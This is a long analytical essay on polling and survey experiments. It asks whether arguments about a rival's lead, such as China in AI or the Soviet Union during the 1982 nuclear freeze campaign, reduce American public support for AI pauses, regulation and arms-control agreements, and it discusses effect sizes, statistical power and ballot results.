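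The war-risk message warned that racing might lead both countries to deploy military AI that they could not fully understand or control, and that an accident could escalate rapidly and involve nuclear weapons. It quoted Elon Musk calling competition for AI superiority the "most likely cause of World War Three". The common-humanity message gave the same warning in the same words but replaced Musk with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who thought that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but also that researchers could create it "for the good of the world".

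Respondents then rated two statements, in random order, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of the race, for example through joint research and common safety standards, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The cooperation statement is closer to mutual restraint, because common standards would bind both countries. The investment statement is nearly the opposite of restraint, although a person could agree with it and still want strict rules for commercial AI.

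The table adds up the weighted percentages in Zhang and Dafoe's appendix. The remaining respondents were neutral or didn't know.

| Group (number of people) | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (510) | 49.4% | 13.8% | 48.5% | 15.7% |
| Stay ahead (505) | 47.8% | 17.0% | 45.9% | 18.5% |
| War risk (493) | 46.1% | 19.8% | 50.3% | 15.7% |
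| Common humanity (492) | 49.7% | 12.9% | 51.2% | 15.2% |

The stay-ahead message had little measurable effect. Agreement with cooperating was 2.6 points lower than in the control group, as the message's supporters would want, but agreement with investing was also 1.6 points lower. The margin of error on each difference is about six points, so both could be due to chance. Respondents in the same survey rated Chinese AI research slightly above American research, so many of them may already have believed the memo's warning.

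The control group had also read about China, and both statements named it. Zhang and Dafoe therefore measured how an extra argument affects people who have just read about a US–China arms race, not the effect of mentioning China itself. If the opening prompt made people less willing to cooperate, it did so in all four groups, so comparing the groups would not reveal it.

After reading about a Chinese arms race, three times as many people in the control group agreed with cooperating as disagreed, even though the statement mentioned the loss of some American advantages. Advocates of an agreement with China could fairly cite that result. However, three and a half times as many agreed with investing as disagreed. People also tend to agree with statements in this format, so both ratios probably overstate support.

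Respondents did not treat investing and cooperating as alternatives. The correlation between their answers was −0.05, which means there was almost no linear relationship. Zhang and Dafoe also say that 29% of those who agreed with cooperating agreed with investing, which is hard to reconcile with that correlation. About 48% of all respondents agreed with investing, and if the two answers were unrelated, the share among supporters of cooperation should be about the same. The correlation and the 29% figure need checking against the raw data before anyone relies on them.

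The report's appendix, *Additional data analysis results*, gives a somewhat more negative correlation, −0.12, among people who read the war-risk message. Zhang and Dafoe conclude that this message made people more likely to see the policies as mutually exclusive. But with about 500 people in a group, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about 0.09 either way, so −0.12 is not reliably different from the control group's −0.06. The messages didn't change the share of people who answered "don't know", which was 12% to 14% in each group. Kinder and Nelson, by contrast, found that hearing reasons leads more people to give an opinion. The results may differ because the control group here had already read a paragraph on the subject.

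### What the 27% measures

The war-risk message is the exception to this pattern of small effects, but it lowered the share of people who agreed with investing in military AI by only about three points. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports this as a decrease "by 27%", which a reader could take to mean that 27 people in every 100 changed their minds, or that agreement fell from 49% to 36%.

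The 27% is a relative drop in an average score. Zhang and Dafoe gave each answer a number, from 2 for "strongly agree" through 0 for "neither agree nor disagree" to −2 for "strongly disagree". They replaced "don't know" with the average of everyone who had answered. The resulting averages in the appendix tables are about 0.61 in the control group and 0.45 among those who read the war-risk message. Calculated from the unrounded averages, the difference is 0.17, or 27% of the control group's average.

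A percentage change in such a score depends on where the scale starts. If Zhang and Dafoe had numbered the same answers from 1 to 5, the averages would have been 3.61 and 3.45, a fall of less than 5%. If the control group had been closer to neutral, with an average of 0.2, the same shift of 0.17 would have been a fall of 84%. By the same calculation, the stay-ahead message lowered the average score for cooperating by about 17%, which Zhang and Dafoe rightly didn't count as an effect.

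A message about catastrophic war raised disagreement with investing in military AI from 13.8% to 19.8% and lowered strong agreement from 23.4% to 18.3%. Nearly half of those who read it still agreed with investing, more than twice the share who disagreed.

Even this effect may be partly luck. The fall in the score is about 2.4 times its standard error, a measure of how much a result varies by chance, and weighting the sample would lower that ratio somewhat. A single result of that size would normally count as significant, but Zhang and Dafoe compared three messages with the control group on two statements, six tests in all. If no message had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one would still look significant about a quarter of the time. The common-humanity message contained the same paragraph about accidents and nuclear escalation, yet agreement with investing was almost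 identical to the control group's. So either Musk's quotation caused the whole fall or some of it was chance.

### How many people an experiment needs

A researcher who finds no difference between two groups needs to know how likely the experiment was to detect a real one. Statisticians call that probability the experiment's power and conventionally aim for at least 80%.

Suppose a pollster asks two groups of *n* people a question on which about half the public says yes. Writing *p* for that share, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The pollster will call a difference significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. But estimates scatter around the true shift, so if the true shift were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the experiment would detect it only half the time. For an 80% chance, the true shift has to be another 0.84 standard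 errors larger, or 2.8 in all. If *d* is the shift, the number of people needed in each group is therefore

*n* = 2.8² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

If *p* is 0.5, detecting a five-point shift takes about 1,570 people in each group (7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0025). Detecting a ten-point shift takes a quarter as many, about 390. Weighting raises both figures. If it added as much noise to an experiment as it seems to have added to AP-NORC's poll, detecting a five-point shift would take nearly 3,000 people in each group.

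Zhang and Dafoe had about 500 people in each group, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about nine points in the share who agree, but only about a one in three chance of detecting a shift of five. Average scores are a little more sensitive because they also count people moving from "strongly" to "somewhat". Still, an experiment of this size would usually miss a real five-point drop in support for cooperating with China caused by the stay-ahead message. The measured drop was 2.6 points, with a margin of error running from a drop of nearly nine points to a rise of between three and four.

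These results do rule out a collapse like the one in the 1982 freeze poll, where support fell from 72% to 30%. About 20 people per group would be enough to detect a change that large, so Zhang and Dafoe would have detected it if the stay-ahead message had affected views on cooperation with China that much. But the 1982 question made the Soviet advantage part of the proposal, whereas the 2018 message was an official's warning that readers could discount. A five-point effect on AI policy would also matter in a close contest, so the lack of a significant effect in 2018 is poor evidence that the China argument is harmless to restraint.

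### Official arguments against the nuclear ban treaty

A later experiment on nuclear weapons found larger effects with fewer people. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which the United Nations adopted in 2017, bans countries that join it from having nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined, and the US government has campaigned against it. In *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022) tested whether the government's arguments work on a public that mostly favours disarmament. They divided 1,219 Americans into five groups of roughly 240, a control group and four that each saw a message against the treaty.

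Three of the messages gave the government's reasons, and the fourth relied on the views of a social group. *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, written for the Institute for Replication by Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), describes the messages and reproduces the effects from the original data. The table shows how much each message changed the share who wanted the United States to join the treaty, compared with the control group.

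| Message against the treaty | Everyone | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions: the treaty has weak enforcement and verification | −19.1 points | −21.9 | −17.1 |
| Security: the US needs its nuclear weapons as protection against other nuclear powers | −17.0 | −27.6 | −7.5 |
| Group cue: opposition from a social group | −10.4 | −17.6 | −4.2 |
| Norms: the treaty undermines the older Non-Proliferation Treaty | −8.4 | −20.0 | +2.9 |

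The two messages with the largest effects closely resemble Reagan's objections to the freeze. The security message was about the danger of giving up weapons that rivals would keep, and the institutions message was about an agreement that nobody could enforce. In the control group, 72% of women and 58% of men wanted to join, or about 65% overall if the sexes were equally represented. On that assumption, support was about 48% after the security message and 46% after the institutions message. Both messages therefore reduced support to slightly less than half, and by Graham's reckoning, public opinion rarely influences arms-control decisions when support is below half.

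This is the best evidence that arguments about what a rival might do, or get away with, can greatly reduce support for restraint. The fall is still much smaller than the 42-point fall in 1982. By this estimate, the treaty lost about a quarter of its supporters when people saw the security message, and rather more when they saw the institutions message. The freeze lost at least 58% of its supporters in 1982, if the follow-up question worked as it seems to have done. One likely reason for the smaller fall is that people could doubt the officials' warnings.

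The treaty would also require more than a freeze or a pause. If the United States joined, it would have to give up its nuclear weapons while Russia and China kept theirs. The experiment therefore tested support for something close to unilateral disarmament, which few Americans supported even at the height of the freeze campaign, so it is a little surprising that nearly half still wanted to join after reading the case against it. Most of them had probably never heard of the treaty before the survey, and opinions formed on the spot are easier to change. The same may be true of opinions about a pause in AI development.

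The messages had little effect on respondents' existing opposition to nuclear arms, according to Herzog and his co-authors. Respondents seem instead to have lost confidence in the treaty as a way to get rid of the weapons. Sceptics of restraint can say that this opposition has no practical effect if an official can talk people out of the policy. Those who think the public would support restraint under certain conditions can reply that respondents were rejecting a treaty that left rivals armed. The experiment can't show which reading is right, because it had no version in which the other nuclear powers joined too. Herzog and his colleagues conclude that majority backing for immediate disarmament "appears far from assured". *Gender Analysis and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, a reply by Herzog, Baron and Gibbons to Daarstad and her colleagues, makes the safer claim that messages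 can "significantly" reduce support for the treaty.

With about 240 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 13 points. The effects of the security and institutions messages are larger than that and very unlikely to be chance. Daarstad and colleagues also describe the other two effects as statistically significant, but the 8.4-point effect of the norms message has a standard error of 4.4 and falls just short of the usual threshold. The true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to 17 points. The finding that opposition to nuclear arms barely moved is also uncertain, because an experiment with groups of this size would detect a five-point change on a yes-or-no question only about one time in five.

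The differences between men and women are even less certain, since each figure comes from about 120 people per group, with a margin of error of about 12 points. Daarstad and colleagues report that the norms message made men more likely to support the treaty, but the rise of 2.9 points is well within that margin. They suggest that different persuasion techniques work on each sex. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that more women favoured the treaty to begin with, so the messages had more supporters to persuade. The main effects barely changed when Daarstad and colleagues counted independents who lean towards a party differently.

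Democrats responded most to the argument about weak enforcement, and Republicans to the argument about security. If AI follows the same pattern, a warning that China will take the lead would work best on Republicans, while Democrats would respond more to a warning that China will cheat. A pollster who tested only the first warning would then underestimate how far Democratic support can fall.

### Autonomous weapons when rivals are building them

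Another experiment, on weapons that choose and attack targets without a human controller, comes closer to the AI race argument. Campaigners for a ban argued that the public found such weapons repugnant. This matters legally because the Martens Clause in the Hague Conventions appeals to the public conscience. The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested the campaigners' claim in a 2013 survey of Americans. In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), she reports that a majority opposed the weapons, including a majority of military personnel, and that people who weren't sure leaned towards precaution.

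In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Horowitz asked a version of an earlier researcher's question and randomly varied the circumstances. Some respondents had to assume that autonomous weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. CNAS, the think tank where he was a fellow, reported in its summary, *Autonomous Weapons in the News* (2016), that both circumstances played a crucial role in people's attitudes and that Horowitz urged modesty about claims to know what the public conscience requires.

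Horowitz also told students in a lecture that support for autonomous weapons was higher among people who heard that other countries were developing them. *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a report in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News, quotes him on people who were told that US adversaries already had the technology: "All of a sudden those morals qualms go away." This is the clearest case of adversary wording reducing opposition to a military technology, but it is a speaker's summary rather than an estimate, and "go away" could describe a large shift or a modest one.

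Carpenter objected that the conditions Horowitz had added made respondents assume the weapons would save American lives, a point that supporters and opponents of a ban dispute. The Soviet-advantage question had the same problem, because the pollster settled a disputed prediction for the respondent. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Horowitz replied that her survey was path-breaking and had been his starting point. Both results can be right, because Carpenter measured opinion when people supply their own assumptions, while Horowitz measured how opinion changes when the survey supplies them.

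A statement that adversaries are already developing a weapon is different because it can be true. Someone may want the United States to have autonomous weapons as long as China has them and still prefer a treaty under which neither does. Higher support for an American weapon is therefore evidence against public support for unilateral restraint, but it is weak evidence about support for mutual restraint. Similarly, a poll in which people back faster American AI development after hearing about China's progress would not show that they oppose a joint slowdown.

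In other countries too, opinion on military AI seems to depend on the circumstances. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, who judged six military uses of AI that varied in lethality and human control. The public was "conditionally permissive" overall. People who saw AI as beneficial were substantially more supportive, but unexpectedly, people who saw more risk in AI were also more supportive. These are correlations, not effects of a message, but they count against assuming that people who fear AI will want their own country to hold back from using it.

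### The missing test of AI rules

No sizeable randomised experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether mentioning China changes support for AI regulation, a slowdown or a pause. The polls from those years that mention a Chinese lead lack either random assignment or a version of the question that leaves this out.

The few experiments that do concern a race with China are far too small. One forum post describes two experiments, with 39 and 40 Americans, that each tested a way of building support for international cooperation and found no significant effect. If half of each sample served as a control group, the effect on a yes-or-no question would have had to be almost 40 percentage points to have an 80% chance of being detected. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes another experiment, in which 42 people from an online channel for readers of the forum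 LessWrong estimated the chances of US–China cooperation, about half of them after imagining themselves as a president facing a Chinese breakthrough in AI. A sample that small, drawn from people who follow debates about AI risk, can't represent the American public.

Larger experiments on AI have studied other questions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which researchers randomly varied the features of packages of rules to measure how much each feature affected people's judgments. In the same survey, agreement that AI requires regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and lowest, though still substantial, in South Africa and India. That general question can't show whether Americans would still agree if they heard that China was ignoring the rules. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered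 experiment on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not yet become a strongly polarising issue, but it concerned the technology's economic effects.

Any national pollster could therefore test in one ordinary survey whether a sentence about China would end majority support for a pause. A poll of 2,000 people split into two halves has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of a little over six points. Detecting a 15-point fall, enough to end the majority for a pause in the Future of Life Institute's survey, takes only about 170 people in each group. Comparing the five versions of a pause question, plus one that says "other countries" in place of "China", would take about 9,400 people to detect five-point differences between any two versions. That is still fewer than Battiston and colleagues surveyed, although theirs were spread over three countries.

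An experiment on AI rules today could understate the effect of the China argument, a problem that Zhang and Dafoe mostly avoided. Trump and others have been making the argument in public, and some people who used to favour a slowdown may already have changed their minds. They would oppose it in every version of the question, so adding a sentence about China would not change their answers. The effect of a sentence saying that China has accepted the same limits may be easier to detect, provided that people believe it, because no such agreement exists and nearly everybody would be hearing the claim for the first time.

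## Whether beliefs about who is ahead drive the answers

People come to a poll with their own beliefs about the rival, whatever the question tells them. Americans may resist restraint because they think the rival is already ahead or expect it to break its promises. If so, people who believe China leads in AI should be the least willing to slow down, and people who distrust Beijing should reject agreements with it.

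The effect of a perceived lead is harder to predict than that, because it depends on the kind of restraint a pollster proposes.

| What a person believes | Rules or a pause for the US alone | A halt that binds both countries |
|---|---|---|
| The US is ahead | Could cost the country its lead | Keeps the lead in place |
| The rival is ahead | Could widen the gap, but there is no lead left to lose | Locks in second place |

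Reagan's objection to the freeze belongs in the bottom right of the table, and the AI race argument mostly in the top left. A person who reasons as Reagan did and believes China is ahead should oppose a US–China pause even if both sides keep to it. The same belief could raise or lower support for domestic rules. Some people will feel that a country in second place can't risk any delay, while others will conclude that there is no longer a lead worth cutting corners to protect. People who expect the United States to fall further behind also have a reason to want a mutual halt soon, while those who expect it to catch up have a reason to wait.

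### The Soviet lead and Soviet promises

Before the freeze campaign reached its height, many Americans already thought their country was militarily behind the Soviet Union. Smith's *The Polls* collects the main survey results up to 1982. In five CBS News and New York Times polls on overall military strength between June 1978 and January 1982, 42% to 44% said the United States was not as strong as the Soviet Union, and 9% to 14% said it was superior. When the same pollsters asked about nuclear strength alone in May 1982, 47% said the United States was weaker, 33% said the two were about equal and 9% said it was superior.

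CBS and the Times also found 72% in favour of a freeze that month, probably in the same interviews. If so, at least 19% of Americans thought their country was behind in nuclear strength and still wanted to freeze both arsenals at their existing levels. That is two-fifths of those who thought it was behind, and the real share was probably larger. If beliefs about the balance did not affect support for the freeze, about 34% of the public would have held both views.

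This is hard to reconcile with the 30% who accepted a freeze that allowed the Soviets an advantage. If more than 30% actually both backed a freeze and believed the Soviets were ahead, some of them must have rejected a freeze when the pollster said it would allow the Soviets an advantage. They may not have connected the two ideas. Or they may have thought the existing gap made little difference when each side could destroy the other, and taken "advantage" to mean something new that Moscow would gain from the deal.

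Beliefs about who was ahead also changed considerably without a matching change in support for arms control. In NBC/AP polls, the share who thought the Soviet Union was militarily stronger rose from 37% in June 1978 to 58% in one 1980 survey, then fell to 38% by March 1982. Support for an agreement limiting nuclear weapons was 67% in June 1978 and 70% in October 1980, when the wording was slightly different. Attitudes to military spending changed much more. In NORC surveys, the share who thought the country spent too little on the military rose from 29% in 1978 to 60% in 1980, then fell to 31% in 1982. Smith attributes the rise to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the later drop to widely publicised increases in the defence budget. Americans who worried about Soviet strength seem to have wanted more weapons while still supporting an agreement to limit them.

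Distrust of Soviet promises worked in much the same way. In four NBC/AP polls in 1978 and 1979, 64% to 71% didn't trust the Russians to keep agreements, yet 62% to 71% favoured a new one limiting nuclear weapons. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of Americans each time wanted an agreement with a country they didn't trust to keep it. Support was lowest in September 1979, when distrust was highest, as the sceptics would expect. But news of a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba also broke around then, and with only four polls the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

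Some of the apparent distrust may come from the question format. In the November 1980 Harris poll, 47% were against signing any agreement because the Russians would break it, but 84% agreed that it was vital for the two countries to limit nuclear arms, so at least 31% agreed with both statements. A few may have thought an agreement was vital but impossible, but others were probably agreeing with whatever the interviewer read out.

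NBC and AP got clearer answers by offering people a choice. In May 1982, 14% wanted the United States to move towards nuclear disarmament on its own, 50% only if the Soviet Union disarmed as well, and 28% not at all. When Gallup offered a conditional option that autumn, it was also the most common answer.

### Who Americans think is ahead in AI

In June 2026, few Americans shared the race advocates' assumption that the United States was ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults in which 12% said the United States was more advanced in developing AI, 36% said China was, 18% said the two were about equal and 33% weren't sure. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents had leaned the same way in 2018.

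Beliefs about who is ahead affect how people interpret the trade-off questions. The question Swartz describes, about stricter rules that might cede the lead to China, assumed that the United States was ahead. A voter who thinks China already leads can choose stricter rules without giving up a lead. Some of the support that remains after people hear the China argument may therefore come from those who don't believe the United States is ahead, although the poll can't show how many.

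Another poll, published a week before Pew began interviewing, had very different results. The British firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Futurism reports that 51% of the poll's American respondents thought their own country was leading, 24% thought China was, and 25% didn't know. Pew's respondents could say the two were equal, but the answers reported from Public First include no such option. Even if everyone who chose "equal" in Pew's survey had picked the United States instead, only 30% would have said it was ahead.

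Question wording may explain some of the remaining difference between the polls. In *People around the world see a winner on AI*, his report on the poll for Politico, Dahlkamp (2026) describes Public First's respondents as judging which country was the dominant AI superpower. A person could call the United States dominant because of its famous companies and huge investments and still suspect that China's technology was more advanced. Whatever the reason, a belief that reverses between two polls in the same month is unlikely to be a firm basis for views on a pause.

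Public First has also asked Americans every year since 2024 whether AI will make society better or worse. In 2024, 39% said better and 34% said worse. The split was 40% to 36% in 2025 and 31% to 40% in 2026. Opinion changed most among those aged 18 to 24, who expected AI to improve society by a margin of 4 points in 2025 and to harm it by 13 points a year later. People who expect AI to do harm have a reason to want it slowed down whichever country is ahead. Dahlkamp reads the results as a sign that the United States may lack the "unified public appetite" to charge ahead.

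### How much leadership matters, and to whom

Pew also asked how important it was for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Overall, 43% said it was extremely or very important, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too or not at all important. The table shows these ratings alongside beliefs about who is ahead.

| Group | China more advanced | US more advanced | Not sure | US leadership extremely or very important |
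|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and leaners | 30% | 17% | 33% | 54% |
| Democrats and leaners | 43% | 9% | 32% | 34% |
| Men | 31% | 18% | 29% | 50% |
| Women | 41% | 7% | 37% | 36% |

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think China is ahead in AI, so if that belief made people resist restraint, Democrats should resist it more. Instead, they were much more likely to tell AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Republicans want their country to lead more than Democrats do, and they are less likely to think it has fallen behind. These figures fit better with the idea that people see less reason to hurry once they think the lead is lost than with the idea that they become desperate to catch up.

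These are still only associations between groups. Party loyalty could shape both answers, since Republicans may be inclined to believe a Republican president who said in June, "We are leading China by a lot," and Democrats to doubt him. The pattern could also be reversed among individuals. Within each party, the people who think China is ahead could be the ones most opposed to a slowdown, and the party totals would not show it. To settle the matter, researchers would need to ask the same people who is ahead and whether they want a pause, then compare their answers within each party.

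Views on the importance of leadership differ even more by age than by party. Only 26% of adults under 30 called it extremely or very important, compared with 37% of those aged 30 to 49, 51% of those aged 50 to 64 and 56% of those 65 and over. College graduates valued leadership more than people without a degree, by 50% to 39%. Yet older voters were also the most likely to put the public interest ahead of innovation in Fox News' May poll. Many apparently want the country to lead but don't think looser rules are the way to do it.

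The RAND survey that Sargent and colleagues analysed found similar differences by age, sex and education a year earlier. According to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 37% of adults gave the importance of American leadership the highest possible score, and 38% did the same for their concern about China becoming the leader. After controlling for age, sex and education, people more familiar with applications such as ChatGPT and self-driving cars thought American leadership more important but were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership.

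RAND concludes that many Americans want to lead in AI because they see its promise, and that their worry about China comes from how they see China in general. This is plausible, though people who already like AI may use it more, in which case familiarity isn't what makes them value leadership. Worry about China varies little with how familiar people are with AI, which suggests that it doesn't come from following the technology closely. Telling poll respondents that China has moved ahead in AI may therefore change what they know about the race without much changing how they feel about China.

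Concern is also lower when a pollster asks about rivals in general. Verasight's *A majority worry about other nations winning the AI race* reports that 60% of 1,509 adults polled in the summer of 2025 were at least somewhat concerned about "foreign nations winning the AI race", but only 16% were extremely concerned and 30% were not concerned at all. RAND named China and used a numerical scale, and either difference could explain its stronger results.

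### Trust in the rival, and opinion outside the United States

Pollsters have asked Americans more often about who is winning than about whether China would honour an AI agreement. Two AI Policy Institute polls from autumn 2023, reported by Corvino and Li (2024) in *Survey*, come close to the second question. In one, 59% of American voters supported an agreement between the United States and China to ban AI in drone warfare, and 20% opposed it. In the other, 71% of adults disapproved of the chip designer Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China. Most Americans thus seemed willing to agree to weapons limits with China while opposing the sale of advanced chips to it.

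In other countries, trust in China to regulate AI largely follows general feelings about China. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) covers 13,696 adults in 12 mostly middle-income countries. Among Peruvians with a favourable view of China, 57% trusted it on AI, compared with 26% of those with an unfavourable view. Across the 12 countries, a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI effectively, 35% trusted the United States and 34% the European Union. People in the 25 countries covered by Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) tended to trust the EU most and China least, but the two surveys covered different countries, so the reversal doesn't show that opinions changed. Trusting a government to regulate AI well is also different from trusting it to keep a treaty.

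People also do not necessarily trust the country they think is winning. In 11 of Public First's 15 countries, including Britain, France and Canada, most respondents thought China was ahead. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that when Public First asked whose AI models people trusted, China drew both strong trust and strong distrust, and Japan did best after people's own countries. People in these countries may not worry very much about the race itself. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third of all respondents put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of geopolitical rivalries.

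*Beyond Killer Robots* tests more directly whether people's view of the world predicts their opinions outside the United States. It surveyed people in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries, and estimated how each attitude was related to their ratings of military AI on a seven-point scale, holding the other attitudes constant.

Hawkishness, meaning a readiness to see military force as necessary and legitimate, predicted support for military AI fairly consistently across the countries. Moving from the most dovish answer to the most hawkish added about one point, while moving from the least to the most positive view of AI's benefits added about 2.7. People with more confidence in the international order were also more supportive, although the researchers had expected more support from those who saw the order as failing.

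Trust in particular powers mattered much less. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI, but support was only 0.2 to 0.3 points higher with complete distrust than with complete trust. Trust in China had no clear relationship with support in any country, including the United States and Taiwan, where people have most reason to see China as a military threat. The researchers added the analysis of separate powers after registering their plan, so it carries less weight than their main results. Supporting military AI also doesn't necessarily mean opposing restraint, since someone could approve of using AI to plan evacuation routes and still want a treaty on autonomous weapons.

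The survey is one of the few sources of data on how Chinese people answer when the United States is the rival. Trust in the United States was related to support for military AI only among Americans and Britons, so Chinese respondents who thought Washington irresponsible were not clearly more supportive than those who trusted it. Support was higher in China and Taiwan than in the European countries, and Chinese and Taiwanese respondents distinguished less between lethal and non-lethal uses.

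In April 2024, Corvino and Li asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two most prestigious universities, about restraint itself. Of these students, 35% favoured a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, and 43% opposed it. American polls in 2023 had found between 51% and 61% in favour of a similar pause. Many more of the students supported regulation, with 85% agreeing that the Chinese government should regulate AI. A Beijing research centre had found the same preference in a separate Chinese survey, where 27% supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 91% supported mandatory ethics and safety rules for large models used in social services.

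The students' reluctance to pause probably had more to do with optimism than with rivalry. Four in five thought AI would do more good than harm, and only 17% worried that it could threaten the human race. Most also saw a need to work with the United States. When asked whether AI would be developed safely without cooperation between the two countries, 61% disagreed and 26% agreed. People tend to agree with statements put to them, so this wording probably led to an underestimate of the desire for cooperation.

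Corvino and Li warn that students at two elite universities can't represent the whole country. The students gave their WeChat IDs to collect a small payment, which may have made them careful on political questions, and their answers on regulation and cooperation match the government's positions. The pause they judged was worldwide, so it would have bound American companies too. Nobody asked them whether they would want China to stop if the United States carried on.

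## Whether support lasts through a political campaign

Respondents in a wording experiment hear about the rival once and answer immediately, but voters in a campaign may hear warnings about it for months, along with other people's replies. Repetition could reduce support more than a single mention does, or the replies could restore it. The 1982 nuclear freeze votes are the best Cold War test of this, and in 2026 some journalists expected the November midterms to provide a similar test for AI.

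### The freeze on the ballot

About one American voter in four could vote on a freeze in November 1982, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* (1982), a television programme from the week before the election. Lowenthal and Freedman counted 25 wins on 28 state and local ballots, including eight of the nine states that voted. The Christian Science Monitor's *A strong vote for nuclear freeze* reported wins in Philadelphia and Miami's Dade County and defeats in two rural Arkansas counties. Those two counties and Arizona, the only state to reject the freeze, may account for all three losses.

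Some ballot measures also included more than a freeze. According to Ballotpedia's *Arizona Proposition 201, Peace Sunday and Nuclear Weapons Freeze Initiative (1982)*, Arizona's measure would have declared a "Peace Sunday" every May, and this may have lost it votes. New Jersey's question, reproduced in Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, proposed spending the money saved on "human needs and tax reduction". That probably helped, since Roper's respondents in 1983 found saving money the most convincing argument for a freeze.

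Activists also chose where to collect signatures, so 25 out of 28 may overstate how well the freeze would have done everywhere. But in western Massachusetts in 1980, a freeze referendum passed even in 30 of the 33 communities that Reagan carried the same day, according to the historian Maar in *A Force to be Reckoned With*.

### California's Proposition 12

Proposition 12 required California's governor to write to the president, urging him to propose to the Soviet Union that both countries stop building nuclear weapons. Supporters' own television advertisements raised voters' main worry, which was whether the Russians could be trusted. In one, an actress says that both sides have enough bombs and then asks, "how can we stop building more if we can't trust the Russians?" She answers that the two countries' leaders should sit down and find a way to stop, which hardly deals with trust. The actor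 Judd Hirsch gave a better answer in another advertisement, promising "No trusting; no guesswork" and saying there would be no deal unless the United States found a way to check on the Russians.

Opponents argued in the official voter pamphlet that the Soviets would accept a freeze only because it served their interests after a huge arms build-up. Voter's Pipeline's *Propositions 12 and 15*, a public television debate from mid-October, gives the fullest account of both sides' arguments. Lawrence O'Donnell, a consultant and former CIA officer, said checking weapons production would require intrusive inspections, which the Soviets had always refused. Robert Nelson, a scientist at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, replied that American satellites could spot an object the size of a basketball. He said the Soviets might build a warhead in secret but would be caught when they tested or deployed it.

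O'Donnell also argued that a mutual freeze would turn into a unilateral one. Once American negotiators had proposed it, he said, Congress would stop paying for new weapons, while Moscow could spend years studying the idea. Nelson couldn't imagine Weinberger halting production before both sides had signed. O'Donnell's prediction was shrewd because only about a fifth of Americans supported a unilateral freeze. It could also come true without any Soviet cheating.

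The measure passed with 52.3% of the vote, 3,871,345 to 3,528,463, according to *Bilateral Nuclear Weapons Freeze Initiative* (1982). The margin was much narrower than in national polls.

| Date | Who answered | In favour of a mutual freeze |
|---|---|---|
| March 1982 | Newsweek poll | 60% |
| May 1982 | CBS News/New York Times poll | 72% |
| October 1982 | Gallup polls | close to 70% |
| November 1982 | California voters, on Proposition 12 | 52.3% |
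| May 1983 | Gallup poll for the National Association of Evangelicals | about 72% |

If Californians' support for Proposition 12 started near 70%, it fell about 18 points by the vote. Vote counts exclude undecided people, and excluding them from the CBS/Times poll too raises its 72% support to 77%, which makes the gap 25 points. On these assumptions, the measure lost between a quarter and a third of its supporters. At least 58% of supporters seem to have changed their minds when CBS and the Times asked about a freeze that gave the Soviets an advantage.

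Both estimates depend on California having started at the national average, which it may not have. Voters also differ from the adults pollsters interview. Poll respondents judged a freeze on its own, whereas by November Californians had heard of a respectable alternative. Senator Jackson, who was running for re-election in Washington state, said in his advertisements that he wanted "not just to freeze, but reduce". The California congressman John Rousselot, who opposed the House freeze resolution, told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that he would favour a freeze based on parity and proper monitoring. A Californian who agreed with either man could have voted no and still wanted restraint.

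The White House had encouraged this. Maar quotes an aide, James Cicconi, who argued in 1982 that the administration could not co-opt much of the movement unless it adopted "freeze language". Another memo advised against deriding people who supported the freeze for moral reasons. So the administration was offering an alternative to the freeze as well as warning about the Soviets, and some of the no votes probably came from people who preferred that alternative.

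National opinion barely moved during this period. Andrew Kohut, the president of Gallup, told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that his firm had focused on the freeze for 15 months, and that support had been high from the start and had changed little since. The March figure is lower, perhaps because 43% of those respondents hadn't heard of the freeze campaign. Support in May 1983 was about the same as a year earlier, even after an election, a presidential offensive and Reagan's speech to the evangelicals.

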